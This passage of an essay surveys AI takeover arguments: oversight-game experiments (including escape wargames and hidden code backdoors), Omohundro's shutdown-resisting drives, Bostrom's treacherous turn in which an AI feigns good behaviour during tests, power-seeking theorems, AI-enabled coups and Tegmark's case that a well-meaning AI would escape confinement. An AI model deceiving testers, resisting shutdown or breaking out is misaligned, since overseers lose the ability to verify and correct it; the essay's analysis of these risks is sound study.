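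This result, too, is about all systems of a certain type. A particular AI could accept only changes that come with a proof of safety, but Gumbau Mezquita would say that it gives up some generality by doing so. If so, the enslaved god's controllers have to choose between an AI they can verify and one that can invent almost anything. The important question is probably how much invention they would lose, and it remains open.

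### How often a weak guard beats a strong prisoner

People accept many machines without an unconditional guarantee of safety. American regulators, for example, want a nuclear reactor to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Tegmark helped Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the equivalent figure for AI oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to supervise a "Houdini" that is trying to get past it. They tested up to 14 models in each game and played weak and strong models against each other in both roles.

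They measured skill with *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. If the Guard has rating E<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini has rating E<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The Guard's chance of winning, p, depends only on the difference between the ratings. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the exponent is 400/400 = 1, so p = 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, and the Guard wins about one game in 11.

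| Guard's rating compared with Houdini's | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 100 points behind | 36% |
| 200 points behind | 24% |
| 400 points behind | 9.1% |
| 800 points behind | 1.0% |

Besides its ratings in each game, each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. Engels and colleagues asked how skill in each role rises with general ability. They expected skill to stay flat while models are too weak to play, then rise, then level off once models play perfectly, as players eventually do at noughts and crosses. The results from a simple counting game fitted this pattern reasonably well.

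The four main games were more complicated. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in *general* rating.

| Game | What happens | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers (Guards) try to identify one secret enemy by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two models (Houdinis) argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge (Guard) picks the right answer | 51.7% |
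| Backdoor Code | One model hides a fault in a program, and the Guard inspects the program for it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides who won | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but at 51.7% it provides almost no oversight. The judge is choosing between two answers, so tossing a coin would succeed half the time.

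These percentages are calculated for *nested* oversight, rather than simply counted from wins. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If game skill rises point for point with general ability and neither role has an advantage, a Guard facing a Houdini 400 points above it in one step wins 9.1% of the time. Splitting the gap into four steps of 100 points makes things worse, because each step succeeds 36% of the time and 0.36<sup>4</sup> is only 1.7%. If the game instead gives the Guard a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps of 200 points succeed 0.76<sup>2</sup>, or about 58%. Chains of supervisors therefore help when the task already favours the supervisor. For each game, Engels and colleagues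 calculated the best number of steps and reported the success rate it gives.

The slopes are more encouraging than the percentages, because extra general ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code it helped the Houdinis more, because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked. They were no better than weaker models at getting a working fault past the Guard.

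### From party games to a superintelligence

The 9.4% for Wargames comes from a role-playing game, so it would be a mistake to read it as the chance of keeping a real superintelligence confined. The would-be escaper hardly played better as its general ability rose, so the figure may be low more because the game is hard for any Guard than because the escaper is clever. The players also only described their actions, and the narrator, another language model, decided what happened. Engels and colleagues note that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. They tried telling the narrator to be strict, but it made little difference.

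The other games have problems too. The hidden faults in Backdoor Code only had to pass automated tests, and were often obvious to humans. Debate assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, but advanced AIs might cooperate to mislead the judge. In every game, the Houdini misbehaved because its prompt told it to, and an AI with its own reasons to misbehave may act quite differently.

The 400-point gap is also an extrapolation. The weakest of the 14 models had a general rating of 1103 and the strongest, a version of ChatGPT from early 2025, had 1377, so no two models in the study were more than 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that they stayed straight. A superintelligence would be much further outside the measured range, perhaps so far that a rating based on which chatbot people prefer would mean nothing.

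The study may overstate the risk, because human controllers can do things that a Guard in a game can't, such as switching the AI off for a month while they think. It may also understate the risk, because a real superintelligence could have options that don't occur to any language model playing Mafia. The study is better evidence about which kinds of oversight improve as models improve than about how often oversight would fail.

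Engels and colleagues also calculated the chance that people stay in control if they have to win this contest repeatedly. If control fails with probability p on each occasion, and a single failure is permanent, that chance is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> after n occasions. With a 1% risk once a year, it falls to a half after 69 years, and with the same risk once a week, after 69 weeks. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but it might fall as people learn or rise as the AI improves. To have an even chance of keeping an enslaved god confined for the 10,000 years that Tegmark's scenarios cover, its controllers would have to reduce the risk to about 1 in 14,000 a year.

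## 2003 to 2014: why an AI with no ill will might remove people

Confining a superintelligence matters only if it would do something terrible after it got out, and in 1993 nobody had a general reason to expect that. Over the next two decades, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, worked out such a reason. The AI they described might remove people without resenting them, because they are in the way of a goal that may itself sound harmless.

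### Paperclips

The best-known example in the subject, an AI that makes paperclips, comes from a short conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom argues that artificial minds needn't have human motives. People rarely make willing slaves, he writes, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal and no desire to revolt. Another could have the top goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, Bostrom imagines well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing an AI's goal, and the AI turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

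Bostrom doesn't mention anyone dying, but it's hard to see how anyone would live on a planet made of factories. The danger comes from the goal of making "as many as possible". One factory could fill an order for a million paperclips and then stop, but an AI with this goal would never finish, so it would have a reason to replace every wheat field with a factory.

He still wanted superintelligence built, with great care but "as soon as possible", because it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. His safeguard was to give it a friendly top goal, which he expected it to keep. If you want X, you have a reason not to start wanting Y when you can see that the change would lead to less X. But a superintelligence whose top goal was to make paperclips would have the same reason to keep that goal.

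All this shows only that a very intelligent AI could have a disastrous goal, not that one would. Nobody is likely to ask for unlimited paperclips. The example would be much more worrying if goals that people might choose led to the same behaviour.

### A chess robot and its off switch

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that they do. By "drives" he meant tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. He presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, with ten minutes to speak, and used a robot that plays chess as his example. The argument in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), goes roughly like this:

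1. The robot's goal is to play chess, and it chooses whichever actions it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Better software would improve every game it plays from then on, so it has a reason to improve itself.
3. A change to its goal would also last. If it came to prefer draughts, its future would be a failure by its present standards, so it has a reason to protect the goal.
4. If somebody switches it off, it plays no more chess. It has a reason to prevent that.
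5. More computers and energy would help it play better. It has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives no weight to the people who lose them.

Steps 2 to 5 all follow from the first without anyone programming them, and almost any other goal in place of chess would lead to the same steps. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about the off switch, whereas people in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

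The logic is simple, but it assumes a robot that can think about off switches. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), on the Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, objects that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the space it searches. The program only compares board positions. A hand reaching for the plug isn't one of them, and no legal move would stop it. This is a good objection to worrying about chess programs, but Omohundro was talking about much more powerful systems, which can predict how their actions will affect the world. A superintelligence could certainly do that, but its goal might still cover only the next answer or the next move, in which case steps 2 to 5 would hardly apply.

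Omohundro also thought that self-improving AIs would turn their goals into a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. He based this on a theorem in economics. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. You will keep driving in circles, using up petrol. The theorem shows that an agent can avoid this kind of vulnerability only by acting as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. An AI that inspects its own design would notice such vulnerabilities and repair them.

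In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh found a gap in this argument. An agent that isn't a perfect maximiser can in theory lose resources for nothing, but in practice it may lose very little. People fall for extended warranties, for example, but most don't keep losing money to the same trick. Becoming a maximiser is also risky, because an agent that reduces everything it values to one number may permanently lose whatever it forgot to include. An AI that understood itself poorly might sensibly refuse to become one.

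They split Omohundro's thesis into two claims. The first, which they thought nearly certain, is that an AI with an ordinary goal *could* develop these drives. The second is that it very likely *would*, which needs extra assumptions. They called it "plausible but unproven" that such an AI would pursue power in ways that kill people.

### Two theses and two motives

Bostrom gave the argument its standard form four years after the Memphis talk. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses.

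The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

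Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He can therefore answer the objection that anything so intelligent would realise that counting sand is pointless, or that killing people is wrong. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an AI could plan brilliantly and lack whatever it takes to understand them. Reserving the word "intelligent" for wiser beings would not make the planner any less dangerous. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, not how likely people are to build a bad one.

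The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five such goals and gave exceptions that people who quote him often omit.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can go on working towards its final goal | Copies or successors would pursue the same goal |
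| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would do other things | Changing a goal would win trust or save storage |
| Thinking better | Its decisions improve | Thinking is costly, or it can get good advice |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same inputs | Development costs more than it returns |
| More resources | Most projects use matter and energy | Rivals already hold them, or it can't use them cheaply |

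He illustrated the third exception with the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a good rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain.

Modest goals aren't automatically safe either. Bostrom considered an AI that wants only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck the count. How worrying this is depends on a condition Bostrom stated, that using the extra resources has no relevant downside for the AI. Suppose it starts with a doubt of one in a thousand and each check halves the doubt. The tenth check then raises its confidence by only about one part in a million. Even a very weak preference for leaving people alone would outweigh that, so an AI that had one would behave quite differently from an AI with only the limited goal.

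The conqueror therefore has two motives for removing people. People are a threat because they can switch the AI off, change its goal or build a rival AI with a different goal. They also use land, energy and materials that the AI could use for something else. Bostrom put both motives in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Both motives apply whether the AI's goal is to play chess, count grains of sand or make paperclips.

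An AI's motive to remove people as a threat weakens as it gains power, because people threaten it most while it still depends on computers they control. But people use resources for as long as they live, so an AI they no longer threaten might still have a reason to take the land under their cities.

### A takeover in four phases

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how an AI with such motives might act on them. According to Katja Grace's reading-group guide, *Superintelligence 8*, the takeover has four phases:

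1. **Before the critical point.** Researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes steadily more helpful in improving itself.
2. **Self-improvement.** The AI does most of the work of improving itself, which starts an intelligence explosion.
3. **Secret preparation.** It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if it has to, escapes from human control.
4. **Open action.** It carries out the plan, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition.

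To get through these phases, the AI would need abilities that Bostrom called superpowers. He listed six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. The AI might begin with a few and use those to acquire the others. For example, an AI that is very good at AI research could design itself better social skills. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together, so being able to out-argue any individual human wouldn't qualify.

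That is a very high standard, and some critics doubt that intelligence alone would meet it. Bostrom pointed out that slightly better brains gave humans enormous power over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied, in a review that Grace quotes, that much larger increases in brain size before humans had no such effect. Bostrom compares the relation between a superintelligence and a human to that between a human and a mouse, but Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far bigger brains than mice, but they don't run the world or endanger mice.

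Davis is right that more intelligence doesn't always bring more power. But human power seems to come largely from building up knowledge and technology over generations, which elephants haven't done, and a superintelligence would start with access to much of what people have learned. It might still need factories, experiments and years of waiting to turn good ideas into power, and people might notice during that time. The third phase therefore has to stay secret for as long as the AI needs.

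### Good behaviour as a strategy

Bostrom called the change from the third phase to the fourth the *treacherous turn*. An AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. When it becomes strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts to reshape the world to suit its final goal. By then it has a decisive strategic advantage, so people can't stop it.

The AI's goal doesn't have to change for this to happen. Suppose it would achieve 100 units of whatever it wants by cooperating forever, 1,000 by taking over, and none by trying and failing. Attacking beats permanent cooperation once its chance of success exceeds 10%. But if the AI has a 20% chance today and expects a 90% chance next year, an attack is worth 200 units on average today and 900 next year. Unless it expects somebody to stop it first, it should wait and behave well until then.

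The same calculation shows why an AI with modest or nearly satisfied goals is safer. If cooperation would give the AI 990 units and a successful takeover 1,000, attempting a takeover is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99%.

Bostrom imagined that the years before an AI turned on people might be reassuring. Driverless cars have fewer accidents as their software gets smarter, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a general AI in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and it behaves better with every improvement. But the rule that was true of the cars stops being true once an AI is smart enough to know that it is being tested.

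That weakens the case for confining an AI to study it, as Chalmers recommended for early systems. Passing a test is evidence of safety only if a dangerous AI would have been more likely than a safe one to fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is dangerous, a safe AI always passes, and a dangerous one passes 80% of the time. After ten independent passes, the chance that the AI is dangerous falls to about 1.2%. If a dangerous AI has worked out the test and always passes, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many times the AI passes.

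Bostrom also described treachery that doesn't involve self-preservation. An AI might let its programmers shut it down because it expects them to build a successor with much the same goal. It might even malfunction in an interesting way so that the engineers who examine it draw a false lesson and trust the next system too much. In another example, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and for years it pursues this honestly by giving good answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it isn't yet strong enough to get away with this, it keeps the idea to itself.

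A treacherous turn is hard to rule out by watching an AI, because good behaviour may not be evidence that it is safe. But an AI's first attempt at deception is unlikely to be perfect. AI systems that improve gradually would probably pass through a stage when they could plan to deceive people but couldn't hide it very well. Some would make clumsy attempts, which would give people a warning. In a fast intelligence explosion, that stage might last only a few hours. A treacherous turn is therefore more plausible if progress is sudden, or if people see the clumsy attempts, fix only the problems they can see and carry on.

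### Three cases out of four

The arguments so far were made in words, and some critics suspected these arguments of attributing human ambition to machines. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and four co-authors tested the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses *Markov decision processes*, which are simple mathematical models of a world. Each has a list of states the world can be in, a list of actions, and the probabilities of what happens after each action. A *reward function* gives every state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

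Here is a small example of my kind of world that such models describe.

 

An AI has two buttons in front of it. The first takes it to a shutdown state it can never leave. The other takes it to a corridor with doors to rooms A, B and C, and it can stay forever in whichever room it picks. It tries to maximize its average reward over an endless future, so only the place where it ends up matters.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to shutdown and the three rooms. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. If the rewards are assigned at random, staying on is therefore best three times out of four. The AI has no survival instinct. Staying on is usually best because three of the four places where the AI could end up require it.

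The result doesn't really depend on chance. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, such as 10 against 3, 2 and 1 for the three rooms, swapping its reward with that of any room makes staying on best. Each assignment that favours shutdown thus has three counterparts that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues used such swaps to prove that, in many environments where an agent can be shut down, at least half the rearrangements of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure to at least three-quarters for one of its small examples.

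The majority grows with the number of rooms. If staying on leads to *n* final states and shutdown leads to one, staying on is best in *n* out of *n* + 1 cases, or 99% for 99 rooms. In Pac-Man, a player about to run into a ghost can reach thousands of outcomes by turning round and only one by dying. So most reward functions favour staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

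Turner and colleagues defined *power* as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Roughly, an agent's power in a state is the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best score it could get from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *R*(*s*) is its reward, and *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how patient the agent is, and the fraction in front keeps scores comparable. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (The match with the three-in-four chance above is a coincidence of the uniform distribution.) Choosing the corridor counts as power-seeking in this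 sense, although it would not alarm anyone.

The AI's choice depends heavily on how patient it is. An AI that cares only about the next state compares the corridor with shutdown and ignores the rooms, so with random rewards it prefers each half the time.

### Goals are not random

The most obvious objection is that developers don't give an AI random goals. They train it to do something they want, and they can try to make it accept shutdown. In the example, they would put the 4 on shutdown whenever somebody asks the AI to stop. The 18 other assignments wouldn't matter, just as a car factory can build cars even though most ways of bolting the parts together don't make one.

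Turner and colleagues accepted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but replied that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The car factory knows what a car is and can test one before selling it, whereas AI developers may not know how to specify the goal they want, and a treacherous AI could pass their tests. But then the argument depends mostly on how difficult alignment is, which the theorem doesn't establish. Suppose developers succeed 95% of the time and their failures produce completely random goals. The AI in the example would then wrongly resist shutdown 5% × 3/4, or 3.75%, of the time. Real failures wouldn't be completely random, though. If training gets a goal slightly wrong, the result might be harmless or dangerous, depending on the error.

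The example also counts shutdown as a single outcome, although the world continues after an AI stops running. If the AI could influence which of three successors people build after shutting it down, and it cared about what those successors did, there would be three final states with the AI shut down and three with it running. Staying on would then be best only half the time. Bostrom raised this case, in which an AI doesn't mind its own end because others will still pursue its goal. How strongly the mathematics favours survival therefore depends on what the AI cares about and how much it can arrange in advance.

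The theorems also concern optimal policies in small, fully visible worlds, and no trained AI is optimal in the real one. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), answers part of this objection by extending the theory to learned policies, but we would still need to know which goals training produces. Turner and colleagues also constructed an environment in which even optimal agents would not seek power under most reward functions.

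Even after these objections, an AI doesn't need human instincts to have a reason to resist shutdown, so the worry is not merely a projection of human psychology. But estimating the probability of a takeover requires evidence about the goals of real systems, which no theorem about all possible goals can supply.

### From control to killing

An AI could try to stay switched on without killing everyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking would disempower anyone else. The rooms and corridor in their example contain no people. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, had imagined a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory. Several more things have to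 be true for an AI that tries to stay switched on to do this.

The threat people pose gives an AI a reason to kill them only if killing them is better for the AI than disarming or confining them. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be able to confine people very effectively. But it might decide that guarding billions of people forever is riskier than killing them once, especially if a single escapee could build a rival. An attempt to kill everyone might also provoke resistance that quiet control would avoid. The threat alone therefore doesn't determine whether killing people or controlling them is riskier for the AI.

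An AI would remove people for resources only if it wanted so much that what they use was worth taking, and cared too little about them to leave it alone. Whether a victorious AI would care enough to spare people is a separate dispute. The AI wouldn't have to decide to kill anyone, just as the engineer in Tegmark's comparison isn't trying to drown ants. An AI that was merely indifferent to people would kill them as a side effect if it covered the farmland with factories or overheated the planet with its computers.

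Bostrom noted that the best plan for an AI might, in some situations, be to promote human welfare. He thought this was a poor guarantee, since an AI that calculates digits of pi would act against people as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them. This could take a long time, because a superintelligence, like Butler's machines, might need people until it had built machines to mine metal, repair power stations and make computer chips.

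## From 2017: the enslaved god, its controllers and its own interests

Omohundro and Bostrom had mostly asked what a superintelligence might want. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark also considered its owners' possible aims and whether the machine would have good reason to object.

### How the Omegas take over the world

Tegmark's opening story, also published separately in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), is about a team that succeeds in keeping its AI confined. The team, called the Omegas, believes Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, so it trains an AI called Prometheus to be extraordinarily good at one task, programming AI systems. The Omegas tell their families they are on a company retreat and launch Prometheus at nine o'clock on a Friday morning. Prometheus is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but vastly faster, and it finishes its first redesign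 of itself by ten. By nightfall they are running version 10.0.

The team then needs money, so Prometheus writes small programs that do paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for work such as transcribing audio. Every dollar the team spends on rented computers earns back more than two, so the money doubles every eight hours. They stop expanding at about a million dollars a day, because more would attract attention.

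For their next product, the Omegas choose animated films, which seem unlikely to help Prometheus escape because people can watch and understand them. The films bring in $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months. The team hires human scientists instead of building robot factories that Prometheus could control directly. They give the scientists research reports by Prometheus and pretend that colleagues at other sites wrote them. Within two years the engineers are making the best computer hardware in the world, which the Omegas use only to upgrade Prometheus. Companies they secretly own sell better batteries, solar panels and cancer drugs.

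The political takeover is slower. The Omegas set up free news channels and spend about two years earning people's trust before trying to persuade them. Parties with the same seven slogans, including tax cuts, free trade and open borders, win election after election. Most of these policies weaken national governments, and an alliance of Omega-controlled companies takes over the services those governments used to provide. The alliance wins the loyalty of the poorest half of humanity with a modest share of its profits, because that half had been earning only about 4% of the world's income. A few dictators who refuse to be bought fall to coups or uprisings. At the end, the Omegas run the planet, most voters think life is getting better, and Tegmark asks what the Omegas plan to do next.

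Some of this is hard to believe, since the whole plan depends on an intelligence explosion over a weekend and on nobody leaking the secret for years while thousands of people work for the shell companies. Tegmark suggests that armed agents might raid the headquarters and take Prometheus for their government, or for another one. The CEO's good intentions would then no longer matter. But the story does separate two kinds of safety that are easy to confuse, because the Omegas' precautions protect them from Prometheus without protecting anyone else from the Omegas.

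### The price of caution

The enslaved god scenario is attractive because people could have a superintelligence's inventions and still run their own affairs. Tegmark thinks some AI researchers aim for this by default when they work on boxing. He quotes Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, who said in 2015 that "Machines are our slaves."

Cautious controllers would get less than this suggests, because they could safely use only technology that people can understand and build for themselves, as the Omegas do. The more they fear a breakout, the more inventions they must reject, so Tegmark expects this future to be more low-tech than futures with a free superintelligence.

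The rule is also hard to apply because understanding comes in degrees. The Omegas' engineers test and master every technique in the reports, but Prometheus chose the techniques and the order in which to teach them. An engineer can know what each part of a chip does and still miss what ten thousand chips could do together. Strict controllers might also reject a cure for cancer because nobody understands how it works, and they would have to explain that decision to patients.

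Whatever the controllers accept from the AI will make them more powerful. Tegmark describes a race between the power of the technology and the controllers' wisdom in using it. If the technology outpaces their wisdom, humanity may destroy itself or the AI may get out. Even if neither happens, the controllers' noble goals may turn into horrible ones over a few generations. He therefore thinks anyone who likes this scenario should urgently study how to govern it, and he lists four balances the controllers would have to strike.

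| Balance | Risk on one side | Risk on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | A single leader is efficient, but power corrupts and succession is risky | Shared leadership is less efficient |
| Inner threats | A clique or one person seizes power | Power breaks up into bureaucracy and factions |
| Outer threats | Outsiders, including the AI, change the leaders' values | The leaders stop learning and adapting |
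| Goal stability | Goals drift until a utopia becomes a dystopia | Goals stay fixed while technology changes around them |

Most organisations collapse within decades. Tegmark's best example of a durable one is the Catholic Church, which has lasted about 2,000 years. Critics accuse it of changing both too much and too little. The Church would have to last five times as long to cover the 10,000 years in his scenarios.

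The table lists ways to fail, and Tegmark doesn't say where the right balance is. Ordinary governments don't know either, but they can recover from mistakes because people can vote leaders out, strike or revolt. The controllers of a superintelligence might be able to prevent all of that. Tegmark imagines a government that makes everyone wear a bracelet, supposedly to fight crime and help in medical emergencies. The bracelet uploads the wearer's location and conversations, punishes small offences with electric shocks, and injects a lethal toxin if the wearer tries to remove it. An automated police force would also carry out an order that human police might refuse, such as killing everyone in some ethnic group.

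### Seizing power without helpers

Davidson and colleagues' *AI-enabled coups* (2025), an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, also centres on the refusal of ordinary people to help. Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse. If AI can do their jobs, a would-be dictator needs far fewer people.

Davidson and colleagues described three routes. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model. That model might then pass the loyalty on to the models it helps design, until systems with the same hidden loyalty are running the army. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade, as the Omegas do.

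None of these routes requires an AI that disobeys its controllers, and better obedience would make all of them easier. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. They also want developers to let outsiders check models for secret loyalties and to give several groups access to the strongest systems, so that no small group has sole access.

With these measures, the AI could refuse its owners' orders to help with a coup, but it would have to judge which orders those are. That may be easy if a general wants to arrest parliament. It is much harder if a president declares a state of emergency that half the country's lawyers think is legal. Most people would presumably still prefer an AI that sometimes misjudges such a case to one that helps anyone with access to it.

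Davidson and colleagues treat coups by people and takeovers by AI as different dangers, but an attempted coup could lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the coup and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. So if an AI took over a country and then handed it to the plotter, that would be at least some evidence that it was aligned with someone.

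### When two powers each have one

Tegmark expects a world with several enslaved gods to be unstable. Whoever believes their AI is the strongest will be tempted to strike first, before a rival catches up. The weaker side will be tempted to loosen its AI's restraints, because losing the war looks worse than risking a breakout. He thinks this will probably end either in an awful war that leaves one enslaved god or in an AI's escape. The rest of his discussion covers the case of a single AI.

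*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to live with the rivalry. It argues that states would sabotage a rival's project to build an AI that could dominate them, first by spying and covert interference, then by cyberattacks, and in the end perhaps by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. The paper calls this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

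Nuclear deterrence is only a partial comparison. It threatens to punish an attack after it happens, and a missile launch is fairly easy to recognise. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so somebody must decide when an ordinary research project has become a bid for domination. They may start a war over ordinary research if they act too early, but the project may be able to defend itself if they wait too long.

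The Omegas would have easily evaded this deterrence. Prometheus becomes formidable in a weekend, and the team later hides its computers in what look like commercial data centres. Deterrence has a better chance if progress takes years and needs enormous buildings that satellites can photograph. Even then, a state that expects sabotage has a reason to move its computers underground, which makes its rivals more nervous. The strategy could gain time, but it doesn't show how anyone could safely keep a superintelligence.

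### Ten years early, a committee

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast in the form of a story, written by a team led by a former OpenAI researcher. In one of its two endings, the AIs kill everyone. The other is a modern version of the enslaved god, in which a leading American company finds evidence that its best AI is working against it. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials stops using that AI, goes back to a weaker one whose reasoning people can read, and develops more capable AIs from it, eventually producing a superintelligence that does what the committee wants.

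Some members realise how much power this gives a small group. They write rules under which the AIs take orders from the committee as a body, never from a single member, and refuse to help any member gain more influence without authorisation. If the committee can't agree, the AIs carry on with their existing orders and obey the law. These rules resemble Tegmark's balances, especially the one about inner threats.

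The rules deal with a plot by one member against the others. They give much less protection to the billions of people who aren't on the committee, since a majority of its members could presumably still agree on something dreadful. This ending is one of Kokotajlo and colleagues' more hopeful guesses about what could happen, not a plan they recommended. It depends on the alignment work succeeding quickly and on a handful of powerful people behaving rather well.

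### Would the controllers control anything?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and now leads it, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligent AI would absorb power rather than grant it. He disputes the assumption, which everyone has made so far, that an obedient superintelligence would make its owners powerful.

He uses "control" to mean that people can understand what the system is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down. Part of his case is that an AI with different goals would resist all this and outmatch its overseers. The previous generation of writers had already argued this, and the more interesting part of his case concerns an AI that doesn't resist.

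Aguirre compares the AI's overseer to a chief executive who lives much more slowly than the company. Suppose the company runs 50 times faster, so that it gets through almost a year of business in one of the boss's weeks. The staff may be loyal and want to follow instructions, but by the time the boss has read one report, they have made thousands of decisions that depended on it. They can stop and wait, in which case the company loses most of its advantage, or they can guess what the boss would want, in which case the boss ends up approving guesses. Rivals who delegate more get ahead, so the pressure to delegate is constant.

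Wiener saw the problem of speed in 1960, and Aguirre extends it to a machine that is trying to help. Owners often get what they want from companies they don't understand, and an AI's controllers might likewise not care who makes the decisions if the AI guesses their wishes well enough. They would then depend entirely on the AI's goals, and the arrangement would look more like Tegmark's benevolent dictator or protector god than his enslaved god.

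AI-enabled coups could still happen if Aguirre's argument is right, because the two apply to different levels of AI ability. An AI that can replace soldiers and civil servants needn't be a superintelligence, and a small group might well control it. If the AI then kept improving, the same group could find itself approving guesses too a few years later.

### A prisoner with good intentions

The AI might also want to leave. Bostrom and Omohundro gave reasons why an AI with almost any goal would resist control, and Tegmark gives an example in which the goal is good.

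In Tegmark's thought experiment, a mysterious disease has killed everyone on Earth over the age of five except you. A group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and told you to help humanity flourish. They need food, but they won't let you out to show them how to plant it, because you might overpower them and not go back. They can't read instructions, so you have to teach them to read first, while they are hungry. You can't show them how to use power tools, because they won't bring anything they don't understand into the cell. Tegmark bets that you would try to break out for their sake.

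Prometheus is in the same position. Suppose the Omegas have given it the goal of helping humanity flourish as fast as possible. It could finish the takeover quickly, but it sees the Omegas stretch it over years, during which somebody else might stop the project. It knows that they programmed its goal, but that gives it no reason to be loyal to them. Evolution gave people a desire for sex because sex produces children, yet people who understand this still use contraception.

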